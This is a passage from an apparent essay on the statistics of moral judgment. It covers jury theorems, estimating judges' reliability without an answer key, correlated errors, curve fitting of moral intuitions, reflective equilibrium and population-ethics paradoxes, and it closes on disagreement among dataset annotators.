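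Disinterested judges may also put less effort into their verdicts. Someone who gains nothing from a true verdict may give whatever answer comes most easily. That may only make her errors more random, in which case asking more people would help.

Suppose affected judges have a stake that shifts all their scores by 10 points in the same direction, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 5. Disinterested judges have no such shift, but their random errors have a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125 for one affected judge and 20² = 400 for one disinterested judge, so the affected judge is the better choice for a single opinion. For the average of 100 independent judges, the mean squared error is about 100 if they are affected and 4 if they are disinterested. With equal numbers of each, the disinterested average is more accurate once there are at least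 four judges per group.

That advantage disappears if the disinterested judges share an error of their own. Suppose none of them knows what the suffering in question is like, and this lowers all their scores by 15 points. The mean squared error of their average is then 15² + 4 = 229, and the affected judges are again more accurate. Free citizens who had never seen a plantation may have been in this position. An observer could reduce this error by letting disinterested judges hear from the people affected before answering, though the judges might still not understand or believe what they heard.

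An impartial verdict may favor one side instead of falling midway between the two. When two people bargain again after one lost out the first time, the earlier loser tends to think she deserves compensation, and the earlier winner disagrees. Spectators with no stake tend to side with the loser. If they are right, averaging the two sides' verdicts would give the loser too little.

Disagreement between opposed judges shows an error only if both are answering the same question. A lawyer may owe her client a loyalty that she doesn't owe the other side, and a father may be permitted to save his own child before a stranger's. If two opposing lawyers, or two fathers, each judge what they themselves ought to do, their answers can differ without either being wrong. The lawsuit experiments avoid this problem because the students judge what settlement would be fair, which shouldn't depend on the side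 they were randomly assigned.

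## Does agreement among many judges show that they are right?

Agreement among judges shows that they are probably right only if each of them tends to be right and their mistakes have separate causes. When both conditions hold, a large group of mediocre judges can be right almost every time. But the verdicts alone can't show that the conditions hold, and there is no independent list of correct moral answers to check them against.

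One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses can be close. A moral realist might expect the same of moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a paper about Delphi, an AI system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, describes this view without endorsing it. A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that the average often reflects the majority or the status quo and is not inherently correct. The analogy provides no way to check the average moral judgment, as counting the marbles does for the average guess.

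### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the hopeful view its classic form in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and makes two assumptions about the judges. Each has the same probability p of answering correctly, which is above 50%, and whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are. Given these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges and approaches 100%. For an odd number of judges n, it is

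P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n.

Suppose each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time. On average, about 61 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

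| Each judge's reliability | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Under 0.01% |

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding enough judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. So an observer needs to know whether the judges are right more than half the time before she can learn anything from the size of a majority.

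The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this requirement doesn't presuppose moral realism. A constructivist can use the theorem too, as long as whatever makes the answer correct is in place before the judges decide. But if "wrong" meant "condemned by most of these judges", the majority would be right by definition and its size would be irrelevant.

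### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Surprisingly, statisticians can often estimate how reliable judges are without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patients' medical records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true entries. For yes-or-no questions, it works roughly as follows:

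1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by taking the majority's answer.
2. Treat the guesses as a provisional answer key and calculate how often each observer makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates as likelihoods to work out how probable each answer is, which gives more weight to the more reliable observers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

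The result can differ from the majority view. Suppose the method estimates that one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time. If the first calls an act wrong and the other two call it permissible, the odds that it is wrong are 9 ÷ (7/3)², or about 1.7 to 1.

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they study a culture whose beliefs they don't know. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed what researchers now call cultural consensus theory, which infers both the culture's answers and each informant's knowledge of them from how often informants agree. The theory assumes that:

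- one answer key applies to everyone
- informants answer independently, given that key
- each informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question

On a true-or-false question, an informant who doesn't know the answer guesses and is right half the time. Someone who knows 60% of the answers will therefore get 80% right.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's knowledge using only the matches between students' answers, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates from the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It missed the one about *Spartacus* because most students wrongly believed that Burton was the star. With only four students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

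Romney and colleagues then applied the method to 24 people in a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. It classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. But 17 of the 24 informants had called polio non-contagious, though it spreads from person to person. Romney and colleagues were looking for the culturally correct answer, so this isn't an error in their description of local beliefs. A value learner that used the same method on moral verdicts could be just as confident about a community's moral code, even if that code were mistaken.

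The method can at least reveal when people don't share a set of beliefs. If a single answer key explains the agreement between informants, one underlying factor should account for most of the pattern. For judgments about the contagiousness of diseases, the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%. When informants sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and the researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about these remedies. An observer could use the same test to avoid pooling moral verdicts from people who judge by different standards.

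### Three judges and two explanations

Suppose three judges say whether each of many acts is wrong. Each is right with probability p, and they judge independently once we fix the truth about the act. Two judges agree if both are right or both are mistaken, and disagree if only one is right, so

agreement − disagreement = p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

If each pair of judges agrees on 68% of the acts, they disagree on 32%, and the difference is 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is either 0.6 or −0.6, so p is either 80% or 20%.

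With three judges, we don't have to assume that they are equally reliable. Write D for 2p − 1, which is positive for a judge who does better than chance. Agreement minus disagreement for any two judges is then the product of their Ds. A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of acts, Ann and Cat on 66%, and Ben and Cat on 62%. Then

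D(Ann) × D(Ben) = 0.48, D(Ann) × D(Cat) = 0.32, D(Ben) × D(Cat) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives D(Ann)² = 0.64. Ann, Ben and Cat are right either 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

How often judges condemn acts doesn't show whether they are reliable. If 60% of the acts are wrong and the judges are 80% reliable, they will call acts wrong 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If only 40% of the acts are wrong and the judges are 20% reliable, the figure is again 56% (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8). Every pattern of verdicts is equally probable under the two explanations, so adding more judges and more acts won't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in choices, which fit a rational person with one reward as well as an anti-rational person with the opposite reward.

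Dawid and Skene's method has the same two solutions, which fit the data equally well. Starting it from the majority's answers will usually lead to the solution in which the judges are mostly right, while starting it from the opposite answers will lead to the one in which they are mostly wrong.

### Can morality break the tie?

Romney and colleagues break the tie by assuming that nobody does worse than guessing, so their model doesn't allow negative values of D. This is reasonable for a culture's own beliefs, because someone who systematically got them backwards could hardly be a member of the culture. It is less obviously reasonable for moral truth, since a whole community can be wrong about something like slavery.

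An observer could instead break the tie with a few moral claims she is sure of. Suppose she is certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and all three judges say so. The chance of all three saying so is 0.8³ = 51% if each judge is 80% reliable and 0.2³ = 0.8% if each is 20% reliable. If she started at even odds, she should now favour the first explanation by 64 to 1. Most people would accept this argument, and I can't see how anyone could break the tie without some such moral premise.

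The result is hard to extend to other questions. The calculation assumes that judges are equally reliable about all acts, but the claims an observer is sure of are likely to be the easy ones. People who are right about torture for fun might still be wrong more often than not about how to treat animals or foreigners. An observer who is unsure about those questions has no test cases for them.

A sceptic might say that both explanations are wrong and that the judges are no better or worse than a coin. If they were also independent, they would agree only 50% of the time, but she can explain the 68% agreement by saying that they learned the same moral code. If each judge follows the code 80% of the time and the code is right about half of all acts, the judges will agree 68% of the time but be right only 50% of the time. To rule out her explanation, an observer needs a reason to believe that the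 judges agree because of the truth and not because of something else they have in common.

### Judges who err together

Voting in secret doesn't make judges independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, use the same concepts, or are sitting in the same hot room. Shared interests can also lead people to make the same mistakes in moral judgments.

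Holding the common causes fixed may make people's remaining errors independent, but it can violate the theorem's assumption that each person is right more than half the time. For example, if people share an upbringing that was misleading about a question, they are likely to be wrong about it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a more realistic theorem for this situation. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability approaches a limit, which is the probability that the shared influences favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

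Suppose people's shared upbringing makes each of them 70% reliable on four-fifths of moral questions and 30% reliable on the rest. A majority of 1,001 such people will be right on nearly all of the first group of questions and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it will be right 80% of the time, and a majority of a million would do no better. If their errors were independent and each person were 62% reliable on every question, which is their average here, the majority of 1,001 would almost never be wrong.

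In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) illustrates the problem with two compasses. The first points north on average, but any reading may be off by up to 90 degrees, equally often to the east or west. Someone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. The second compass is set to a single reading of the first and varies randomly around that direction. If that reading was 30 degrees too far east, the second compass will average 30 degrees too far east however long anyone watches it.

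Beckstead notes that the second compass is still better than nothing, because the reading used to set it was some guide to north. Its owner would be wrong only to treat a thousand readings as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. She would do better to find other compasses that were set separately, because their initial errors would tend to cancel out.

### How many judges is a crowd worth?

We can calculate how much evidence shared error destroys. Suppose n judges score an act, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

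σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of N independent judges would have a variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

N = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
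| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If judges' errors have a modest correlation of 0.2, a thousand judges carry about as much information as five independent ones. In the earlier equation for scores, this correlation arises when the shared error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 20, since 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2. The average of a thousand scores will then typically be about 10 points from the truth, even without a constant bias.

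Even so, the average is much more accurate than one person's score. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if a combination of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's judgment. This crowd is wise by that definition, because the expected squared error is about 100 for the average and 500 for a random member. But a single judge without the crowd's shared error, whose random error had a standard deviation of 9, would be more accurate than the average of all thousand.

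The formula is hard to apply to moral judgments because ρ is the correlation between people's errors, which nobody can observe. We can measure how strongly their answers are correlated, but some of that correlation may exist because they are all responding to the truth. In their model, Romney and colleagues attribute all of it to the answer key, but someone who attributes it all to shared error will reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

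### Which kinds of agreement are more telling?

An observer who can't measure ρ can still look for agreement that the known causes of shared error don't explain, such as agreement among people with opposed interests. Suppose people who would gain from an act condemn it 40% of the time if it is wrong and 5% of the time if it isn't, while people who would lose from it condemn it 95% and 60% of the time. A condemnation then multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 8 if it comes from someone who would gain, but by only about 1.6 if it comes from someone who would lose.

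| Who condemns the act | Multiplier, if they judge independently | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who would lose | 2.5 | 71% |
| One who would lose and one who would gain | 12.7 | 93% |
| Two people who would gain | 64 | 98% |

Agreement among people with opposed interests is much better evidence that a verdict is right than agreement among people who all benefit from it. Agreement among people who all judge against their own interest is better still, which is why the Quaker slave owners who turned against slavery are such impressive witnesses. But opposed interests cancel only the errors those interests cause. A meat company and its workers may disagree about wages but share an interest in thinking well of slaughterhouses.

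Agreement between separate traditions can be stronger evidence than agreement within one, because separate traditions may not share the same errors. Suppose three traditions each have a thousand judges, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors within each tradition and none between traditions. Together, the three thousand judges provide about as much evidence as 15 independent judges, whereas 3,000 judges from one tradition provide only as much as about 5.

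Real traditions are rarely so separate. Christianity and Islam both drew on Judaism, so when all three condemn the same act, we shouldn't count that as three independent discoveries. If Street is right, natural selection gave people many of the same evaluative tendencies, even in societies that never had contact. Similar interests may also have led societies to the same mistake. The ancient Greeks and the Aztecs both accepted slavery, which suited the most influential people in both societies. Agreement between distant traditions is most convincing when we wouldn't expect it from either biology or the interests of the powerful, such as agreement that people must be kind to strangers who can't repay them.

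### Agreement after people hear from one another

When people learn what others think, they may correct their own mistakes or merely copy the others. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much people change their verdicts when they see others' verdicts but not the reasons for them. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others say who was at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of the dilemmas, and some then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed with them. All participants judged the same two dilemmas again.

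Seeing the percentages tripled the share of judgments that weakened, from 5.3% in a control group to 15.9%. A judgment counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. Among judgments not already held with maximum confidence, seeing the percentages also tripled the share in which participants became more confident, from 8.6% in the control group to 25.9%.

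These participants may have been reasonable to treat the percentages as evidence. But an observer who counted their second verdicts alongside the original Reddit verdicts would count some evidence twice. To avoid this, she should collect verdicts before people see how others voted. Chen and colleagues also showed some participants how certain each side was. Participants in the minority wavered less when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. As the researchers point out, this might help a minority resist pressure when it is right, but it might also make its mistakes harder to correct.

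Unlike a tally, discussion lets people share facts and arguments. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports an experiment in which a live crowd answered factual questions. Combining as few as four answers that small groups had agreed on gave better results than combining the answers of thousands of individuals. So discussion may improve judgments enough to more than make up for the loss of independence.

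In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) used almost the same design for moral questions, with crowds of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated the acceptability of four controversial acts, including an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, on a scale from 0 to 10. Groups of three then had two minutes to discuss each act and agree on a rating if they could.

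Groups were more likely to agree if the members with the lowest and highest ratings were unsure and the member in the middle was confident. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues conclude that confident moderates act as mediators. They considered whether ratings had drifted towards the middle just because people answered again, but several of the main results didn't appear in a control group whose members rated the acts twice without talking.

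This explains how groups reached agreement, but gives little reason to think that they agreed on the truth. Suppose two people rate slavery 0 and 10, and a third confidently rates it 5. Mediation would pull them towards 5, though the right answer is surely 0. Discussion also didn't reliably make people more moderate. A group's average rating became more extreme in 41% of the debates and less extreme in 43%. To run a moral version of the factual experiment, researchers would have to check whether the groups' answers were more accurate, but they would have no way to score them.

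If three people discuss a question for two minutes and agree on a number, an observer should count it as one judgment instead of three. How much weight that judgment deserves depends on what changed people's minds. If they agreed because one member pointed out a relevant fact, the group has probably improved its answer. But two minutes is also long enough for two tired people to give in to a confident third.

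### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, and his colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. According to PsyPost, they ask people for their own answer and how popular they expect each answer to be, then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose a hundred people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 of them say yes. Those 65 predict on average that 80% of people will say yes. The other 35 know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they predict 70%. The average prediction is 76.5% (0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70%). Since only 65% said yes, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it.

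The method works here because people who know the truth also know about the common mistake, while those who make it don't realise they are wrong. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says that experts can usually predict what non-experts will think, but he accepts that minorities can also be wildly wrong. His team's experiments included questions about state capitals and trivia, so the researchers could check whether the minority whose answer the method selected was better informed.

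The same pattern can arise in ethics without any special knowledge. Suppose 20% of people think it is wrong to eat meat. They predict that 15% of people will agree with them, and everyone else predicts 10%. The average prediction is 11%, which is below the actual 20%, so "wrong" is surprisingly popular. But if 20% of people belonged to a sect that forbids dancing, and everyone made the same predictions, the method would imply that dancing is wrong. Vegetarians and members of the sect both know that most people disagree with them, because they are often told so.

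A surprisingly popular verdict may still be useful evidence about what people think. If many people privately condemn a custom but keep quiet because they believe everyone else approves, an anonymous survey would find that more people condemn it than anyone predicted. An observer would have reason to doubt that the apparent agreement was real.

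## How much should a noisy intuition count against a moral theory?

A single noisy intuition should count only slightly against a moral theory. Several can add up to strong evidence, but only if their errors have separate causes. Beckstead has seen some philosophers reject utilitarianism mainly because they think no number of headaches could be worse than a death. Others rejected hedonism mainly because of Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. He thinks neither objection alone should convince anyone who otherwise finds the theory promising.

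### Fitting theories to intuitions

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) compares choosing moral principles to fitting a curve to data. Suppose a scientist measures the height of a falling ball at ten moments. She could draw a curve that wiggles through all ten points, but the wiggles would mostly reflect errors in her measurements. A smooth curve that narrowly misses most of the points would probably predict the ball's height at other moments better. In ethics, intuitions are the data points and theories are the curves. Beckstead adopts the idea and insists it is more than an analogy, because he thinks intuitions really are a kind of data.

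Each hypothesis has two parts, a moral theory and an account of how intuitions go wrong. Bayes' rule scores them together:

P(theory and error account | intuitions) ∝ P(intuitions | theory and error account) × P(theory and error account)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior. Beckstead says it depends on background knowledge, on general standards such as a preference for simplicity, and on hunches.

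The more error an observer expects in her data, the more she should rely on her prior. If the data were infallible, a single mismatch would refute a theory. If they came from a device that displayed "6" whatever it measured, she would have to rely entirely on her prior. Moral intuitions presumably fall between these extremes.

### Why noise favours simple principles

Suppose someone considers ten broken promises, and seven seem wrong to her while three seem permissible. One principle implies that all ten are wrong, and another makes exceptions for exactly the three that seem permissible. Suppose also that her prior probability for a principle falls by a factor of five with each exception, so the second principle starts out 125 times less probable than the first.

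| Reliability of her intuitions | The three cases favour the exceptions by | After including the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 729 to 1 | Exceptions favoured, 5.8 to 1 |
| 80% | 64 to 1 | No exceptions favoured, 2 to 1 |
| 60% | 3.4 to 1 | No exceptions favoured, 37 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | No exceptions favoured, 125 to 1 |

Hanson gives the same reason for preferring simple curves when data are noisy. Large errors scatter the points so widely that it is hard to tell whether a bend in the data is a bend in the underlying curve.

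The factor of five is invented, and nobody knows the right figure. Beckstead thinks that someone undecided between a theory with many separate duties and rule consequentialism, which has fewer adjustable parts, might move significantly towards rule consequentialism. He doesn't claim to know how far anyone should move towards simpler theories.

In a blog post, *Minimal Morality*, Hanson asks what people should believe if their intuitions are extremely noisy. He looks for the simplest pattern in them and finds it in trivial cases, such as the intuition that if you drop a pencil and want it back, it is fine to pick it up. He concludes that an outcome is better the more each person wants it, which brings him close to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. But nobody else cares about the pencil, so the case fits egoism just as well.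 To choose between the two theories, we need intuitions about conflicts between people, which are much less trivial. In an earlier article, Hanson is more cautious and says that expecting large errors "might, but need not" lead to utilitarianism.

Errors may also be concentrated in one subject. Hanson suggests two signs of a mistaken intuition: it arose from a historical accident, and it hides a bias towards oneself or one's group. He argues that intuitions about health care show both. People think they pay for relatives' treatment to make those relatives healthier, but on his evolutionary account they are largely showing loyalty. He would therefore set these intuitions aside and apply principles that fit our intuitions about other subjects. That is reasonable if the same principles apply to every subject, which people who think health is special deny.

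### One counterexample or five?

Suppose a theory implies that an act is permissible, and its only rival implies it is wrong. The act seems wrong to someone whose intuitions about such cases are right 60% of the time. Her chance of having this intuition is 60% if the rival is true and 40% if the theory is true, so the intuition counts against the theory by a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Five independent intuitions of this kind count against it by 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1.

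| Intuitions against the theory | Odds against it | Its probability, from 50% | Its probability, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 40% | 73% |
| Five variations on one case, sharing a single error | 1.5 | 40% | 73% |
| Five that are equally likely to be independent or to share a single error | 1.7 | 38% | 71% |
| Five independent ones | 7.6 | 12% | 35% |

The third row is surprisingly close to the second because agreement among the five intuitions is a sign that they share an error. Five intuitions always agree if they share an error, but rarely do if they are independent.

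Beckstead argues that if our intuition about the headaches case is mistaken, our intuitions about its variations probably are too, just as every reading from a wrongly set compass is off in the same direction. Dozens of variations, though easy to invent, may therefore not show that utilitarianism misses a whole section of the curve. Beckstead advises critics to look for different kinds of counterexample. They could add a case about punishing an innocent man and another about breaking a promise to a dying friend. All three intuitions could still share an error if they had a common cause, such as natural selection, so their causes need to differ as well as their topics.

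The number of cases the critics tried also matters. A true theory would conflict with about 40 of 100 independent intuitions that were each 60% reliable. Five counterexamples are therefore weak evidence against a theory if the critics searched through a hundred cases to find them.

Beckstead also answers an argument that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. This is correct as a rule of probability, but it doesn't mean that a theory contradicting a 60% reliable intuition can be at most 40% probable. Suppose two theories start out equally probable and disagree about 11 cases. Independent intuitions, each 60% reliable, support the first theory in eight cases and the second in three. The first is then 88% probable, so each of the three intuitions against it has only a 12% chance of being right, although it would have had a 60% chance if considered alone.

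One counterexample can be enough to reject a moral theory. Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose ten people live in torment at a wellbeing of −100, and someone adds 90 more at −90. The average rises from −100 to −91, so the theory implies that the world has improved. Derek Parfit used a case like this against the theory, and Beckstead accepts it as decisive. He gives three reasons: the people who proposed the theory didn't intend this result, they had been thinking about people with good lives, and almost everyone is sure that adding miserable lives is bad. If that last intuition is 99% reliable, it counts 99 to 1 against the theory. That is stronger evidence than eleven independent intuitions would provide if each were 60% reliable.

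### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers more often use a method without numbers, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts with her considered judgments, looks for principles that fit them, and revises the judgments or the principles when they conflict. In the "narrow" version, she makes only minor changes to her initial judgments. In the "wide" version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology.

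Hanson treats reflective equilibrium as the result of something like curve fitting. This helps explain how two people with the same intuitions could reach different conclusions, because one may expect more error in them or have a stronger prior for simple principles. Rawls allowed that judgments can be distorted, and thought a person might give one up more readily if she could explain the distortion.

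Daniels added a rule, similar to the warning about shared errors, that a background theory should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principle already fits. Suppose someone thinks that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. She then defends the principle with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices, but she believes that theory only because it helps to justify her original judgment. The theory adds no support for the principle, so if the judgment counted 1.5 to 1 in the principle's favour, treating the theory as separate, equally strong evidence would wrongly raise that to 2.25 to 1.

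Peter Singer complains that wide reflective equilibrium is close to vacuous, because its defenders can treat any criticism of their intuitions as one more background theory. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this, but says the method does rule out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another should be excluded. Curve fitting specifies more definitely how to combine evidence, but an observer still has to supply the error rates, and in ethics these will mostly be guesses.

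### Should some kinds of intuition count for more?

Huemer (2008) argues in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that we should distrust intuitions that are specific to one culture, that favour the person who has them, or that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. He also argues that intuitions at different levels of generality are prone to different errors.

| Kind of intuition | Example | Main risk, according to Huemer |
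|---|---|---|
| Concrete | You must rescue this drowning child | Emotion, culture and evolution |
| Mid-level | Adultery is wrong | The same biases, plus forgetting unusual cases |
| Abstract | The right act always has the best consequences | Forgetting unusual cases |
| Formal | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Few obvious risks |

Formal intuitions don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad. Huemer trusts them most because people seem to see why they must be true, instead of generalising from typical examples. When someone proposes a counterexample to one, philosophers tend to call the counterexample a paradox instead of simply giving up the principle.

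Formal intuitions do not by themselves establish which acts are right, but they can conflict with common moral views. Suppose one act would take one unit of wellbeing from Ann and give Ben two, while a second would take one from Ben and give Ann two. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another may condemn both acts. But doing both leaves each person one unit better off, which seems permissible. These judgments conflict with the formal principle that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. Huemer acknowledges that defenders of the common view could reply that the second act is no longer a forbidden harm once someone has done the first. He uses the example only to show how a common view might need revision.

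Huemer's approach seems to conflict with Scanlon's refusal to favour any class of judgments in advance. The conflict is smaller if one first brings in evidence about bias as a background theory and then discounts intuitions accordingly. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a version of reflective equilibrium that keeps intuitions but checks them for bias.

Huemer also argues that people can learn from intuitions that are mostly false. Suppose a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the two who agree are almost certainly right, because the chance of any two picking the same wrong plate at random is about one in 145 million. He suggests that true intuitions will similarly tend to fit together, while false ones will not.

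This works for licence plates because there are billions of possible answers and the witnesses haven't conferred. When the only possible answers are "wrong" and "permissible", two people who guess at random agree half the time. A single bias can also produce many false moral intuitions that fit together. A man biased towards his own nation may think its wars were just, its borders fair and its enemies cruel. Huemer's other criteria would exclude some of these intuitions, so much of the protection against bias comes from those criteria.

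### When strong intuitions contradict each other

In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, we can find evidence of mistaken intuitions without knowing the right answers. Beckstead describes Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which compares three possible populations. The wellbeing figures here are illustrative.

| Population | First 10 billion people | Second 10 billion people |
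|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | Do not exist |
| A+ | 100 each | 60 each |
| B | 85 each | 85 each |

Four claims each seem plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people with good lives.
2. B is better than A+, because it has more total wellbeing and no inequality.
3. A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.
4. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

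Claims 2, 3 and 4 imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts claim 1. At least one of the four must therefore be false, so nobody can consistently have an average confidence above 75% in them.

We can calculate how the contradiction should affect our confidence in each claim, though it doesn't show which one to reject. Suppose an observer has 90% confidence in each of the first two claims, 70% in the third and 99% in the fourth, and at first treats them as independent. Once she learns that they can't all be true, her confidence should fall to 77% in each of the first two, 32% in the third and 98% in the fourth. The third claim, in which she was least confident, loses the most, and Beckstead himself doesn't find it deeply compelling for populations of this size.

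Larry Temkin's spectrum paradoxes have a similar structure. In Beckstead's example, two people suffer electric shocks for nine years. Each step doubles the number of people and shortens the shocks by 10%, which seems to make things worse. After 199 steps, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people suffer for less than a quarter of a second each, which seems better than where the series began. If we count each step as a separate claim, the contradiction is weak evidence against any one of them, because one false claim out of about 200 would remove it. The contradiction is much stronger evidence against the general principle that such a trade always makes things worse.

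Gustaf Arrhenius has identified five more impossibility results in population ethics. Beckstead points out that a few philosophers found most of the known results, and he expects there are many more. If so, every complete theory will contradict some strong intuition, and philosophers shouldn't reject one theory for a fault that all its rivals have in some form. A vague theory may seem to avoid this problem only because nobody can tell what it implies.

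### Does curve fitting suit ethics?

One objection is that statistical reasoning has no place in moral philosophy because moral philosophers can discover truths by thought alone, whereas scientists rely on observations. Beckstead replies with an example from mathematics. Suppose a student wonders whether every differentiable function is continuous, but can't prove it. She has a test for continuity that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If she tests 20 differentiable functions, about four will seem to be counterexamples even though the theorem is true. She would be foolish to reject the theorem after the first one. This is a good reply to the objection, but unlike a moral philosopher, the student may eventually be able to check her test against a proof.

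Another objection is that moral truth may not be simple. Beckstead notes that Temkin and Thomas Nagel are deeply sceptical of using simplicity as a guide in ethics. He doesn't answer them, but says that his main arguments don't depend heavily on simplicity. Scientists can defend a preference for simple curves by showing that such curves predict new measurements well. A simple moral theory might also predict people's new intuitions well, but that would be evidence about people's intuitions, not about moral truth.

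Unless someone already favors simple principles, learning that her intuitions are noisy should make her less confident rather than move her toward a simpler principle. Suppose the woman who considered ten broken promises starts out thinking that every combination of right and wrong across the ten cases is equally likely. If her intuitions are independent and 60% reliable, the principle with three exceptions has only a 0.6% chance of being right about all ten cases (0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006). The principle with no exceptions has a 0.2% chance. She should slightly prefer the complicated principle but have very little confidence in it.

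The most serious objection is that priors are partly intuitions too, and may contain the same errors. Beckstead accepts that judgments about general principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. Huemer points out that some reasons for doubt don't come from moral intuition. Psychologists could show, without making any moral judgment, that a bias produced an intuition. But such a finding only removes evidence, and the observer still needs some moral starting point.

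Suppose a simple principle seems obviously true to someone, but one of its implications seems wrong to her. She has no other reason to accept or reject the principle.

| Reliability of her intuition about the principle | Reliability of her intuition about the case | Probability of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |

Learning that all her intuitions are less reliable than she thought doesn't by itself change how probable the principle is. The principle becomes more probable only if her intuitions about cases are less reliable than her intuitions about principles. Huemer gives some reason to expect this, since people usually feel more strongly about cases. But people also choose principles that suit them. For example, those who imagined working longer hours were more inclined to favour equal hourly pay. Rehren also found that judgments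 about difficult dilemmas were about as stable over time as answers about general moral statements, so the general judgments don't seem less noisy, though they could still be less biased.

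## When annotators disagree about right and wrong, is someone mistaken?

Annotators are the people who label examples for a dataset. If two of them answer the same question differently, and it has only one right answer, at least one of them is mistaken. But annotators often read a scenario differently or assume different facts, so they may not be answering the same question. Some moral questions may also have no single right answer. Researchers can test for differences in reading and in factual assumptions, but no test on annotators can show whether a purely moral disagreement has a right answer.

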